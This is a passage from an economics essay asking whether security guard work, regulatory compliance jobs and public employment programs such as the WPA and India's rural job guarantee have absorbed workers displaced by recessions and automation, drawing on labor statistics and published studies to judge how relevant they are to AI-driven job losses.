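Even that 1 percent is doubtful. The count fell to 695,000 in 2008 and was 745,000 in 2009, so guard work did not grow during the worst of the recession. The whole increase appears in 2010, and by 2012 it had gone. In 2013 the count dropped by another 99,000, or 13 percent, which is hard to believe when the economy was recovering. The survey covers about 60,000 households a month, few of which include a guard, so the estimate can change a lot by chance. The survey also adopted new occupational codes in 2011 and 2020, which can move people into or out of an occupation without any change in their work. Between 2003 and 2013 the full-time series fell by 9,000, while the larger official count that Quartz used rose by 105,000.

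The pandemic is a clearer case, and it points the other way. The number of full-time guards fell from 790,000 to 673,000 in 2020, when unemployment reached its highest level since the 1930s. The new codes may account for some of the fall, but closed stadiums and empty office towers also needed fewer guards. By 2025 the number had risen to 761,000, which was 11,000 more than in 2007.

Absorption could take longer than a recession lasts. American factories lost more than five million jobs between 2000 and 2010, many of them to machines and imports. The number of full-time guards rose by 214,000 in those years, equal to about 4 percent of the factory jobs lost. From 2000 to 2013, the gain was only 22,000, or less than half of 1 percent. Neither figure suggests that guard work was an important destination for factory workers.

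Guard employment grew sharply around the 2001 recession, but the cause was the September 11 attacks. In *Security guard employment before and after 2001* (2007), the Bureau of Labor Statistics examined payrolls in the security guard and patrol industry. Between 2001 and 2002, Los Angeles County added 5,071 guards (16.6 percent) and the county that contains Boston added 1,321 (41.5 percent), while Manhattan, where the World Trade Center had stood, added only 1,180 (5.7 percent). Employment fell in 2003, although unemployment was still rising, and then grew to about the level it would have reached at its usual pace of 1.1 to 3.3 percent a year. Because guard jobs and unemployment both rose between 2001 and 2002, data ending in 2002 could wrongly suggest that one caused the other.

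### Where laid-off workers found jobs

There is little evidence on the workers themselves. In *Reemployment following worker displacement in 2011–2013 by industry* (2014), the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported on people who had lost jobs they had held for at least three years because a plant closed, work ran short or the employer abolished the position. Of the 765,000 who lost manufacturing jobs, 59 percent had a job in January 2014, 23 percent were unemployed and 18 percent had stopped looking. Reemployment was higher among construction workers (68 percent) and transportation workers (69 percent).

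About 450,000 former factory workers had therefore found new jobs, but the Bureau did not break those jobs down by occupation. Growth in guard work is unlikely to have supplied many of the jobs, since the estimated number of full-time guards was lower in 2013 than in 2011. Some of the workers probably became guards anyway, by filling jobs that other guards had left.

In its occupational profile *Security Guards and Gambling Surveillance Officers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 162,300 openings a year between 2024 and 2034 in an occupation with 1.27 million jobs, or about one opening a year for every eight jobs. Nearly all of them arise because guards move to other occupations or leave the labor force. Guard work could therefore take in many laid-off machinists without adding much to total employment.

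### Prisons in counties that had lost industry

Prison building is a better test than national totals, because a prison opens in a known place at a known time and researchers can compare that place with others. The number of American prisoners rose almost fivefold between 1980 and 2010, to more than 1.6 million. Many rural communities whose traditional industries were declining competed for the new prisons because they wanted the jobs, and some offered free land, roads or cheap utilities. According to the Open Society Foundations' *Big Prisons, Small Towns*, a prison created an average of 35 jobs for every 100 inmates.

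The earliest national study found no such benefit. Hooks, Mosher and colleagues (2004) collected data on all American prisons and compared growth in income and employment across some 3,100 counties between 1969 and 1994, adjusting for factors including population, infrastructure and education. Prisons made no detectable difference in metropolitan counties or in rural counties that were already growing quickly. Among rural counties that had been growing slowly, which most needed jobs, employment grew less in those with a prison.

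Hooks, Mosher and colleagues (2010), in *Revisiting the Impact of Prison Building on Job Growth*, extended the analysis to 2004 and divided it into seven-year periods. New prisons were associated with growth in public employment between 1976 and 1990, but generally not afterward. The results were worst in rural counties that lagged in education.

Glasmeier and Farrigan (2007), in *The Economic Impacts of the Prison Development Boom*, compared rural counties where state-run prisons opened between 1985 and 1995 with a control group. They found a limited effect overall. In persistently poor counties the prisons may have reduced poverty, as residents received less in government transfers and earnings from state and local government jobs rose in places with relatively healthy economies. Even there, the researchers saw little sign that the structure of the local economy had changed.

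In all these studies, a prison can seem to be at fault for a decline that had other causes, because a county that volunteers for a prison may have worse prospects than its statistics show, perhaps because its largest employer is about to leave. Chirakijja (2018), in *The Local Economic Impacts of Prisons*, addressed this problem in Texas by comparing communities that won state competitions for new prisons in the late 1980s and early 1990s with communities that bid and lost. The losing communities make a good comparison because they had wanted a prison too. Chirakijja also studied 230 prisons that opened across the United States in the 1990s, comparing places with and without them after adjusting for earlier conditions.

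Total employment in counties that gained a prison rose by 1 to 2 percent. In a county with 20,000 jobs, that is 200 to 400 more, about what the prison itself would employ. Apart from a temporary boost to construction, Chirakijja found no effect on private employment in either direction, though promoters had promised that the prisons would bring in other businesses. Unemployment in counties with prisons was also 5 to 11 percent less sensitive to the state's unemployment rate. If a downturn raised the rate by 2 percentage points in a similar county without a prison, it would rise by about 1.8 or 1.9 points in a county with one.

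Chirakijja's results deserve more weight than the negative ones because the rejected bidders are a fairer comparison. The results show that guard labor can add jobs to a struggling area and keep them there in a recession. But the gain was small and depended on a state budget. When states ran short of money after 2008, some began to close prisons. Michigan planned to shut three prisons and five prison camps, which would have eliminated more than 1,000 jobs.

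More jobs in a county need not mean jobs for its unemployed. The sociologists Mosher and Hooks, in *Don't Build it Here Revisited*, collected figures on who got the work:

- In Corcoran, California, residents of the host county filled 40 percent of the jobs at a new prison.
- In Missouri, people from outside the host county filled more than two-thirds of the prison jobs.
- In Ontario, Oregon, 62 percent of the roughly 870 prison employees lived across the state line in Idaho, where houses and property taxes were cheaper.

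Union seniority rules let experienced officers transfer in from other prisons, and many local people lacked the education or experience for the better jobs. Prisoners often did the cleaning and other low-paid work that local people could have done. At Corcoran's rate, a prison with 350 jobs would hire 140 people from the county, and nobody recorded how many of those had been out of work. The officers who transferred in left vacancies at their old prisons, so a job that went to an outsider may still have helped someone, though probably in another county.

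Prisoners also competed with workers outside. In 1994, Oregon voters passed a ballot measure requiring all prisoners to work 40 hours a week, and Mosher and Hooks report that prisoners took over thousands of public jobs as a result. A count of prison officers would not show this direct crowding out.

The geographer Ruth Wilson Gilmore made the best-known argument that prisons absorbed the economy's surpluses. In *Golden Gulag* (2007) she described four that California could not put to use after the 1970s: farmland that was no longer profitable, money that investors wanted to lend, government agencies with spare capacity, and workers whom industry no longer needed. Building prisons used all four at once. The state borrowed the money, bought the land and filled the cells largely with people from cities that had lost jobs.

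Gilmore's account fits California's history well, but most of the people it describes as absorbed were prisoners. A prison with 35 jobs for every 100 inmates locks up nearly three people for each one it hires. Gilmore includes prisoners deliberately, as Bowles and Jayadev did when they counted them as guard labor, because the argument is about how a society manages people it has no work for. It doesn't support the hope that displaced workers will find jobs as overseers. Longer sentences and new drug laws also filled the prisons, and legislators might have passed those laws even if factories had kept hiring.

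### South Africa

South Africa is the strongest case for the view that security work absorbs people without jobs. Guards there must register with a public regulator, the Private Security Industry Regulatory Authority, which counts those who are employed. The figures for 1997 and 2007 come from the Mail & Guardian's *Private security industry rockets in SA, study shows* (2009), and the 2014 figure comes from News24's *More private security than police, army in SA*. The rest come from reports to Parliament, BusinessTech's *The public service that private companies are quietly taking over* and Mabena's *Private security 'opens door to crime'* (2026).

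| Date | Employed guards | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 115,331 | Mail & Guardian |
| 2007 | 307,343 | Mail & Guardian |
| 2014 | 487,058 | News24 |
| 2018/19 | 534,289 | Parliamentary Monitoring Group |
| March 2022 | 586,042 | Parliamentary Monitoring Group |
| March 2023 | 577,444 | Parliamentary Monitoring Group |
| 2024 | almost 609,000 | BusinessTech |
| September 2026 | 637,675 | Mabena |

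The number of guards in South Africa has grown more than fivefold in 29 years. Guards now make up nearly 4 percent of the country's employed people, compared with less than 1 percent in the United States. No other example of guard labor has grown on this scale for so long in a country short of jobs.

Unemployment rose even as the security industry grew. The official rate went from a little under a quarter of the labor force in 2008 to about a third in mid-2025, when more than 8 million people were looking for work, roughly twice as many as in 2008. The industry added about 330,000 guards between 2007 and 2026, or one new job for every dozen people who joined the unemployed. It shrank slightly in the year to March 2023, when about a third of the labor force had no work.

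Nobody seems to have traced what South African guards did before, so the claim that they would otherwise have been jobless is an inference, though a fairly persuasive one. With a third of the labor force unable to find work, probably few of them had another job waiting. Even if some guards left other jobs, their former employers could easily have replaced them with unemployed people. The growth in guard numbers may be somewhat overstated, because a guard who moves from an unregistered firm to a registered one adds to the count without adding a job.

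Fear of crime and distrust of the police are the likelier causes of the growth, which the supply of willing workers does not explain. The number of guards rose by 167 percent between 1997 and 2007, while the number of police officers rose by only 18 percent. By 2024, according to BusinessTech, only 22 percent of people trusted the police. Unemployment may contribute to crime and so to the demand for guards, but employers hire guards because they want protection, and they stop hiring when they have enough, however many applicants remain.

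The regulator's performance plan for 2024/25, reported by Daily Maverick (2025), listed more than 2.8 million registered security officers, of whom 577,444, or about one in five, were employed in security. Some of the others have surely found different work, retired or emigrated. But low barriers to entry have also let far more people register than there are new jobs. In 2021/22 the regulator registered 121,094 officers, according to the Parliamentary Monitoring Group, while the number employed rose by 5 percent, or about 28,000.

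A public attempt to train people for the industry has gone badly. The regulator ran a training program tied to the Unemployment Insurance Fund, and in June 2025 a committee of the Parliament of South Africa (2025) recommended suspending the regulator's director and chief financial officer over irregularities and possible fraud in the program. In June 2026 the president authorized an investigation into a training contract worth 130 million rand, and investigators searched the regulator's offices that September (SAnews, *SIU executes search and seizure operation at PSIRA*, 2026). In a speech published by the ACDP, *PSIRA must ensure stronger compliance in the private security sector* (2026), a member of Parliament said that only 118 of 6,500 trainees had reportedly gained accreditation. The figure comes from an opposition politician and the investigation has not finished, but if the figure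 is even roughly right, the program moved almost none of its trainees into guard work.

The Small Arms Survey's *A Booming Business* (2011) estimated from a review of 70 countries that private security firms employed between 19.5 and 25.5 million people. The Guardian later extended the data to 81 countries and estimated more than 20 million, in an article the Pulitzer Center republished as *The Industry of Inequality* (2017). India alone may have as many as seven million guards. The two totals cover different countries and rely on sources of different ages, so they can't be used to measure the industry's growth.

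The Guardian's reporting also helps to explain why poorer countries employ so many guards. Market researchers told the newspaper that demand is especially strong in developing countries because low wages make guards cheaper than security technology. Rita Abrahamsen, a professor at the University of Ottawa, said that most African governments had made little attempt to regulate the industry, and thought this was because it provided jobs. Uganda and Sierra Leone have helped to recruit their citizens for guard work abroad. This evidence suggests that guarding becomes a mass employer where wages are low.

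### Getting hired, and what the job pays

Guard work is easy to enter in the United States. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a guard typically needs a high school diploma and learns the job in a few weeks. Most states require a license, and applicants must usually be at least 18, pass a background check and complete some training. Many states recommend only about eight hours of training before the first assignment. A laid-off clerk or a graduate who has not found work could meet these requirements within a month, although a criminal record may disqualify an applicant.

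Britain, like South Africa, appears to have more guard credentials than guard jobs. The SIA, which licenses British guards and door staff, reached half a million registered licenses in 2024–25. The Guardian's last figure for working guards in Britain was 232,000, in 2015. The comparison is only suggestive, because the figures are ten years apart and the license covers more than guards.

Pay is the larger drawback. The median American security guard earned $38,370 a year in May 2024, 22 percent less than the $49,500 median for all workers, and a tenth of guards earned less than $29,800. Prison officers earned more, at $57,950, which helps explain why towns wanted prisons. According to SAnews' *Public hearings into private security sector underway* (2015), South African guards told public hearings in 2015 that they worked 12 hours a day. Wages then averaged 3,000 to 4,000 rand a month, and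 the guards were asking for a minimum of 5,000 to 7,500.

Guards are paid little partly because most do not work for the organization they protect. Guarding and armored car firms employ 59 percent of American security guards and rent them out to clients. The economists Arindrajit Dube and Ethan Kaplan estimated that this outsourcing lowers a guard's wage by 8 to 24 percent, according to the think tank CEPR. In official figures for 2024, guards at contractors had a median wage of $37,530, compared with about $44,000 for those on the payroll of schools and hospitals, though their duties may differ too.

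CEPR also found that public employers pay guards 20 to 50 percent more than private ones, and that unionized guards earn 24 to 38 percent more than non-union guards. Organizing is harder for guards than for most workers because American labor law bars them from sharing a bargaining unit with other employees at their workplace. Some firms also cut costs illegally. In 2023 the Department of Labor ordered a California company to pay 54 guards a total of $78,000 after finding that it had denied them overtime pay and disguised the hours in its records.

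Guard work is easy to get for an office worker who has lost a well-paid job, but it is a poor replacement. It suits a young person with no experience better, since a modest first wage may still beat unemployment.

The number of guard jobs is unlikely to grow much. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the United States to have 5,100 more guards in 2034 than in 2024, a rise of less than half a percent, while employment in all occupations grows by 3 percent. A year earlier, it projected 26,600 more guards from 2023 to 2033. At the rate of AI job losses that Goldman Sachs estimated, the 5,100 additional jobs would offset about ten days of losses. The Bureau says it expects so little growth partly because cameras with AI can now do some of the watching.

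## Compliance work and the rules that create it

Guard jobs are easy to get but pay poorly, so few displaced office workers would choose them. Compliance work is closer to what those workers already do. Compliance workers help organizations follow legal rules and show that they have followed them. For example, a bank employee might check that every mortgage file contains the disclosures the law requires.

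Guards protect an owner's property, and the owner decides how much protection to buy. Compliance staff check that an employer follows the law, which may protect people the employer would rather ignore, such as customers, patients or neighbors. Quality control is checking that the employer would want even without a law. One way to tell compliance work from quality control is to ask what would happen if legislators repealed the rule. A bank would probably stop checking for disclosures, while a car maker would go on testing brakes because unsafe cars would lose it customers. Many tasks serve both purposes. For example, a drug factory tests its pills for purity both to satisfy inspectors and to avoid poisoning people.

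### Measuring compliance work

Compliance work is hard to count because most of it is scattered through jobs with other titles. Trebbi and Zhang (2023) built a measure called RegIndex to find it in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*. They started from O*NET, a US government database that lists about 22 tasks for each occupation. They searched its 19,636 tasks for explicit words such as "regulation" and looser ones such as "law", "permit" and "compliance". They then read the matches and removed false ones, such as tasks in which "code" meant software, leaving 829 tasks.

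Trebbi and Zhang score each of these tasks between 0 and 1. A task with an explicit keyword starts at 1, and a task with only a looser keyword starts at 0.75. They then multiply this by the share of the task that concerns regulation. For example, a task that involves keeping up with six subjects, one of them government regulation, scores 1/6. An occupation's regulation-task intensity, or RTI, is the average score of all its tasks, with more weight on the important ones. Compliance officers have the highest RTI, 0.343, which Trebbi and Zhang interpret to mean that these officers spend 34.3 percent of their working hours on regulation.

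The last step uses confidential records from a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of about 1.2 million workplaces, which report how many people they employ in each occupation and what they pay them. For each workplace,

RegIndex = 100 × Σ(RTI × employees × wage) / Σ(employees × wage)

where both sums run over all the occupations in the workplace. Take a firm with a wage bill of $5 million that employs two compliance officers at $80,000 each and nobody else who deals with regulation. Its compliance spending is 0.343 × $160,000 = $54,880, and its RegIndex is 1.1 percent.

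Between 2002 and 2014, the average firm spent 1.34 percent of its wage bill on compliance by this measure. A later version of the paper, by Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), adds a broader measure that includes tax compliance and scores tasks more generously. By that measure, the average is 3.33 percent. Across the economy, compliance spending in 2014 was $79 billion by the first measure and $239 billion by the second, or $289 billion with equipment included.

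Compliance spending grew by about 1 percent a year after inflation, roughly half as fast as the economy. On the narrow measure, its share of all wages rose from 1.49 percent in 2002 to 1.59 percent in 2014. That increase was worth about $5 billion in 2014, enough to pay some 113,000 people the average wage in the sample. At the rate Goldman Sachs estimated, AI would eliminate that many jobs in seven months.

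More recent figures show the same slow rise. Andrews, Turban and Tyros (2026), in the OECD working paper *Regulatory compliance costs and productivity*, used a similar method with a wider definition. They found that compliance in the United States rose from 4.0 percent of wages in 2012 to 4.2 percent in 2024. In Europe it rose from 3.7 percent of employment in 2011 to 3.9 percent in 2023, and in Australia it stayed at about 4.5 percent of wages.

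RegIndex probably misses some growth in compliance work. Trebbi and Zhang apply a single edition of O*NET to every year, so the index changes only when firms hire a different mix of occupations or change relative pay. If a new law gives nurses an extra half hour of forms a day, the index does not change. The index also leaves out work that firms buy from outside lawyers and accountants, although in trade association surveys, outside advisers account for only 2.8 percent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 percent in manufacturing.

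The extra half hour adds to compliance work without creating a vacancy for a displaced worker, and most compliance work seems to be of this kind. The American Action Forum's *The Paperworkers* (2013) estimates that private employers paid their compliance officers about $7.5 billion in 2012. Counting 34.3 percent of that gives $2.6 billion, or roughly 3 percent of Trebbi and Zhang's narrow total for 2014. People such as nurse practitioners, benefits managers and insurance clerks do most of the rest alongside their other duties. In a survey of Japanese workers, Morikawa (2025) found that nearly half did some compliance tasks, which took up nearly 20 percent of all working time.

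Compliance work's share of the wage bill rises with firm size up to about 500 employees and then falls. According to Trebbi and colleagues, the share at mid-sized firms is 47 percent higher than at the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than at the largest. Many rules exempt small firms or treat them lightly, while large firms can give the work to a few specialists and spread the cost. If rules on AI follow this pattern, a handful of very large AI users would need fewer compliance staff than many mid-sized ones with the same total payroll.

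### Counting compliance officers

Compliance officers are a small part of compliance work, but theirs are the jobs a displaced worker could apply for. The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and the same survey for May 2007, May 2011 and May 2023. The last column subtracts the three levels of government from the total.

| Year | All compliance officers | Federal government | State and local government | Other employers |
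|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 146,670 | 41,550 | 53,430 | 51,690 |
| 2007 | 231,910 | 88,440 | 55,900 | 87,570 |
| 2011 | 210,510 | 51,590 | 55,270 | 103,650 |
| 2023 | 383,620 | 63,590 | 73,480 | 246,550 |

The total falls between 2007 and 2011 only because the official list of occupations changed. IPUMS's *ACS Occupation Codes (OCC)*, a guide to the matching census codes, shows the old compliance category splitting into compliance officers and transportation security screeners, who search passengers at airports. The federal government took over airport screening after the September 11 attacks, which probably explains why its count in the old category more than doubled by 2007. The average federal compliance officer earned $22.78 an hour in 2007 and $34.59 in 2011, as one would expect if many lower-paid screeners had left the category. Much of the growth in "compliance" before 2007 was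 therefore guard labor.

The last column is a better guide, because the screeners were federal employees and many government compliance officers enforce rules on others instead of helping their employer follow them. Outside government, the number of compliance officers grew nearly fivefold in 21 years. Total spending on compliance grew slowly, so counting compliance officers alone exaggerates how fast compliance work as a whole has grown.

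Estimates for the latest years differ. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Compliance Officers* profile puts the total at 436,400 in 2025, on a slightly different basis from the table. Data USA's *Compliance officers*, which draws on a large census survey, shows growth of 69 percent between 2014 and 2024, to about 345,000. But the Bureau also reports that, in a smaller household survey, the number of men working full time as compliance officers fell from 145,000 in 2023 to 130,000 in 2025. This drop could be chance, or an early sign of the cuts to compliance staff that some employers have made since 2025.

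The Bureau projects that compliance officer jobs will grow 4 percent between 2025 and 2035, adding 16,700 jobs, or about one month of AI job losses at the Goldman Sachs rate. Its past projections for this occupation have been much too low. According to the American Action Forum, a think tank critical of regulation, the Bureau expected the occupation to grow 8.9 percent between 2000 and 2010, but it grew 60.8 percent. The Bureau's previous projection, which appears in O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, was 430,300 compliance officers in 2034, fewer than the Bureau now counts for 2025.

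The 4 percent forecast could easily be wrong again, since nobody can predict which laws Congress will pass. But even if the number of compliance officers doubled by 2035, the 436,000 new jobs would fill less than a third of the 1.5 million white-collar job gap estimated by the Burning Glass Institute.

### What happened after new rules

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, required publicly traded companies to report on their internal financial controls. It mostly did not apply to private companies. Simkovic and Zhang (2019), in *Measuring Regulation*, used this difference to test an early version of the index. They compared workplaces of publicly traded companies with private workplaces of similar size in the same industry and state. After the act, the compliance share of the wage bill rose sharply at the publicly traded companies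 relative to the private ones. A general trend toward more compliance work would have affected both groups, so this is good evidence that the law caused the increase.

Trebbi and Zhang ran similar comparisons for other rules. Compliance spending by credit card companies rose after a 2009 law limited the fees they could charge, while spending by other lenders stayed flat. Hospitals' compliance spending rose relative to that of animal hospitals after the Affordable Care Act of 2010. Oil and gas companies' compliance share fell after a 2005 law exempted them from some environmental rules, and rose after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 led President Obama to tighten regulation. Compliance jobs can therefore disappear when the politics change, even if the industry is doing well.

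Written requirements seem to affect firms' compliance spending more than inspectors do. Trebbi and Zhang measured changes in requirements by the hours of work that 12 federal agencies expected their rules to create, and changes in enforcement by the number of regulatory staff at those agencies. When they tested both together, requirements had a clear effect on spending, while the effect of enforcement was about half as large and not statistically significant.

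The largest recent wave of financial rules came with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the American response to the 2008 banking crisis. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told shareholders in 2014 that by the end of that year the bank would have added 13,000 employees to its regulatory, compliance and control work since 2012. In *Rise of the "Quants" in Financial Services*, Makridis and Rossi (2020) studied the whole sector, measuring regulation by counting words such as "shall" and "must" in federal rules. They found that a 10 percent increase in this measure went with about 8.7 percent more compliance officers relative to other occupations in the same industry.

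Large laws don't always lead to large-scale hiring throughout an industry, however. The American Action Forum found that compliance employment had grown faster in health care and company headquarters than in finance, and suggested that banks had moved existing compliance staff onto the new rules.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation is a closer parallel to rules that require people to oversee AI, because it requires some organizations to fill a specific role. Since May 2018, public authorities have had to appoint a data protection officer, as have companies whose main business involves large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale use of sensitive data. In 2016 the International Association of Privacy Professionals, a trade body, forecast that Europe would need at least 28,000 of these officers, and later that year it forecast a need for 75,000 worldwide. By May 2019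 it estimated that about 500,000 organizations in Europe had registered one.

The forecast and the 500,000 registrations count different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the forecast was far too low. Under the regulation, a group of companies can share one officer, an outside contractor can serve many clients, and an employee can hold the post alongside other duties. An accountant who adds "data protection officer" to an existing title appears in the register without filling a new job. German law had also required many companies to have such an officer long before 2018. The registrations show that the law led to widespread appointments, but they don't measure how many people it employed.

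### Whether the timing fits displacement

Between 2007 and 2012, the number of private compliance officers in the United States rose by 31.5 percent, from 87,570 to 115,160, while total employment fell by 3 percent. The American Action Forum suggests that these jobs are partly insulated from recessions because companies must obey the law even when sales fall. But the gain of 27,590 jobs equals only about 0.3 percent of the 8.7 million jobs lost in the recession.

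The growth also had little to do with a surplus of workers. The banking crisis led to both the layoffs and the rules, so compliance hiring and unemployment rose together without either causing the other. Sarbanes-Oxley was a response to fraud, and the European regulation was a response to the collection of personal data. The biggest increase in private compliance officers in the table, about 143,000 between 2011 and 2023, came while unemployment was mostly falling or low, apart from the pandemic.

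Compliance work is therefore only weak evidence that oversight work grows where displacement rises. AI could repeat the coincidence of 2008 if it takes jobs and also frightens legislators into passing rules. The number of oversight jobs would then depend on what the rules required, not on how many people were looking for work.

### Who gets the jobs

No study in this literature traces what compliance officers did before taking the job, so the evidence on absorption is indirect. The job requirements are reasonably encouraging for young graduates, who make up much of the group that AI has affected so far. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a compliance officer typically needs a bachelor's degree but no related experience, and learns the work on the job. Some employers prefer applicants with a background in law or auditing. The median salary was $80,730 in May 2025, 58 percent above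 the median for all workers and about twice what a guard earns.

The Bureau expects about 32,700 openings a year, many of them to replace people who leave. That is about a sixth of the jobs AI would eliminate each year at the Goldman Sachs rate, and displaced workers would compete for these jobs with everyone else who wants well-paid office work. A displaced clerk without a degree would not qualify for most of the openings.

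Rules may even hurt clerks. Makridis and Rossi found that a 10 percent increase in financial regulation was associated with 5 to 6 percent more jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics within finance, relative to other occupations. They argue that rules make routine work more expensive, since employees must prepare disclosures and correct errors, so banks hire programmers and analysts to automate it. The number of technical workers in finance rose from about 460,000 in 2009 to 640,000 in 2017. In 2011, around 70 percent of them had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 46 percent of other finance workers.

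The more routine an occupation was, the worse it did as rules accumulated. Makridis and Rossi contrast quantitative analysts, whose work is much more mathematical than routine, with loan interviewers, whose work is about as mathematical as it is routine. If they are right, a bank that faces new rules may hire an analyst and lay off some of its interviewers, adding to the number of displaced workers.

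Makridis and Rossi conclude that technical jobs came at the expense of low- and middle-skilled workers, but their estimates don't establish this. They compare occupations within the same industry and year, which can show that routine jobs did worse than technical ones but not that the number of routine jobs fell. To check whether regulation was the cause, they used professional services, such as consulting, as a comparison group. Between 2002 and 2017, federal restrictions grew by 66 percent in finance and 15 percent in professional services, and the link between rules and technical hiring was much stronger in finance.

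That check is useful, but banks were also building mobile apps in those years, and much of the surge in bank patents that the two economists cite as evidence involved mobile technology and data analysis. Counting restrictive words is also a crude way to measure regulation. Trebbi and Zhang point out that, by this count, regulation of oil and gas increased after the 2005 law that loosened it. The paper's publisher, the Mercatus Center, is generally skeptical of regulation, so it has some interest in the finding that rules put ordinary workers out of work. The finding is plausible, but I would not rely much on its exact size.

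The OECD's *Time for a regulatory reset* (2025) treats absorption as a problem, describing growing regulation as having absorbed scarce labor. Andrews and colleagues associate the rise in American compliance costs since 2012 with labor productivity 0.5 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Where workers are scarce, a new compliance post mostly takes someone from other work, so crowding out is high and net absorption is low. The same post takes less from the rest of the economy where many graduates can't find office jobs.

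### Graeber's claim about administrative jobs

In the essay *On the Phenomenon of Bullshit Jobs* (2013), the anthropologist David Graeber gave a more sweeping account of why such jobs multiply. The essay began with John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that technology would bring a 15-hour working week within a century. Machines replaced much of the work in farming and industry, but instead of gaining leisure, people moved into administration, finance, corporate law and public relations. Graeber thought that many of these jobs were pointless even to the people who held them, and that they persisted because idle people are a political threat and because many people regard work as a moral duty. In a 2018 book, Graeber described one type of pointless worker as "box tickers", who let an organization appear to do something it is not doing, and included some corporate compliance staff among them.

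If Graeber is right, economies create office work when machines take over other work, and AI oversight could be the next example. The best-known evidence was a 2015 YouGov poll in which 37 percent of British workers said their job made no meaningful contribution to the world.

Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2022), in *Alienation Is Not "Bullshit"*, tested Graeber's theory on large surveys of working conditions in the European Union. The share of workers who rarely or never felt that they were doing useful work fell from 7.8 percent in 2005 to 4.8 percent in 2015, whereas Graeber's theory implies that it should be large and rising. Cleaners and refuse collectors, whose work Graeber considered plainly useful, were more likely to call their work useless than legal professionals and administrative managers were. Soffia, Wood and Burchell concluded that bad management explains the feeling better than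 the content of the job does.

Walo (2023) reached a different result in *"Bullshit" After All?*, using a 2015 survey of 1,811 American workers. About 19 percent said they rarely or never felt their work was useful to society. After adjusting for working conditions, people in finance and sales were more than twice as likely to say this as people in occupations Graeber did not consider pointless. Managers and office assistants were also more likely to say it. The two studies cover different countries and ask different questions, since a worker can feel useful to an employer without feeling useful to society. Walo's results support Graeber's view of which jobs seem pointless, while those of Soffia and colleagues count against the claim that such jobs are multiplying.

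Neither survey can show why the jobs exist or whether the people in them had lost other work. The history of compliance is better evidence of why they exist. Compliance spending rose at listed companies when Sarbanes-Oxley applied to them, and fell in the oil and gas industry when Congress relaxed its rules. A general need to keep people busy would not explain changes in particular industries at particular dates. American compliance spending also grew at only half the pace of the economy between 2002 and 2014, although machines and imports were eliminating millions of factory jobs in those years.

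## Workfare and public employment programs

Governments sometimes create jobs because people need them, whereas demand for guards and compliance officers depends little on how many people need a job. Hiring for these public programs rises with unemployment, and many of the jobs go to unemployed people. Public employment is therefore the best historical support for the idea that one kind of work can absorb people who have lost another.

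Governments provide work through several overlapping types of program. Workfare programs pay support only to people who do assigned work. Public works are projects such as roads, drains and parks, which a government can plan to use many workers and few machines. The number of places depends on the budget. A job guarantee is a standing offer of a public job to any eligible person who asks, so the number of places depends on how many people apply. India's rural guarantee offers manual labor on public works. Hungary's public works were also workfare, because people who refused a place could lose their benefits.

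### Self-targeting

A program that offers good jobs attracts people who already have work. Screening them out is hard where most people work informally, because nobody keeps reliable records of who is out of work. Many governments rely instead on self-targeting, which means paying so little, or assigning such hard work, that people with better options stay away.

Low pay in a public employment program reduces deadweight, the share of places that go to people who would have had work anyway. Suppose a program pays 300 rupees for a day of digging. A mason who earns 500 rupees a day will not apply. A farmhand who finds work at 280 rupees on one day in four earns 70 rupees a day on average, and gives up those earnings by joining, for a net gain of 230 rupees a day. If the program paid 550 rupees, the mason would join too, and that place would add 50 rupees to the mason's income but nothing to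 employment.

According to Ideas for India's *How reforming India's workfare programme raised private sector earnings*, the programme relies mainly on its work requirement to reach only people in need. The only other restriction is that it is limited to rural areas.

Self-targeting would also keep out most of the people AI has affected so far. A graduate who cannot find an analyst's job can often get work in a shop, and would take a digging job only if shop work had disappeared too. A program for displaced office workers would have to offer better work and pay, which would attract more people who could have found a job without it.

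### Five programs

Most of the figures below for India and Argentina describe the programs at or near their largest. The cost of the Argentine program comes from *Argentina*, a case study from the Levy Economics Institute. The cost of the Indian program comes from Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2017), *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs*, and its current pay comes from the news agency IANS (2026), *VB-G RAM G Act*. All the Austrian figures come from Kasy and Lehner (2025), *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*.

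| Program | Years | Peak enrolment | Pay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works Progress Administration, United States | 1935–1943 | About 3.3 million in 1938: 6% of the labor force, nearly a third of the unemployed | $19 to $94 a month at the start, by skill and region | About $11 billion in all, a little over 1% of national output |
| Plan Jefes y Jefas, Argentina | From 2002 | About 2 million in 2003: 13% of the labor force | 150 pesos a month for about 20 hours a week | Under 1% of GDP at the outset |
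| Rural employment guarantee, India | From 2006, under a new law since July 2026 | About 112 million in 2020–21: roughly a fifth of the labor force, for part of the year | 327 rupees a day on average since July 2026 | 0.5% of GDP in 2011–12 |
| Public works, Hungary | Expanded from 2011 | About 220,000 in 2016: 5% of the labor force | About 79,000 forints a month, some 70% of the minimum wage | Under 1% of GDP |
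| Marienthal job guarantee, Austria | 2020–2024 | 62 in the first cohort: about 1.5% of the local labor force | Minimum wage under collective agreements, about €1,500 a month in 2020 | Budget of €7.4 million |

The four national programs were all large. At its peak, the Works Progress Administration (WPA) employed 6 percent of the American labor force, which would be about 10 million people today. That is more than six times the Burning Glass Institute's estimate of 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs.

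President Franklin Roosevelt's government set up the Works Progress Administration (WPA) in 1935, when about a fifth of the labor force was out of work. Most of its workers built roads, schools and parks, but it also employed teachers, musicians and writers, and paid them more than laborers. How much it reduced unemployment depends on whether its workers are counted as employed. The usual historical series counts them as unemployed, because their jobs were a form of relief, and puts unemployment in 1938 at 19 percent. In 1976 the economist Michael Darby counted them and other relief workers as employed, and arrived at about 12.5 percent.

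The WPA and other relief programs probably crowded out some private jobs. Price Fishback and other economic historians studied monthly records for American cities and found that private employment fell and private earnings rose after relief work increased. Roosevelt ended the WPA in 1943, when war production had left employers short of workers.

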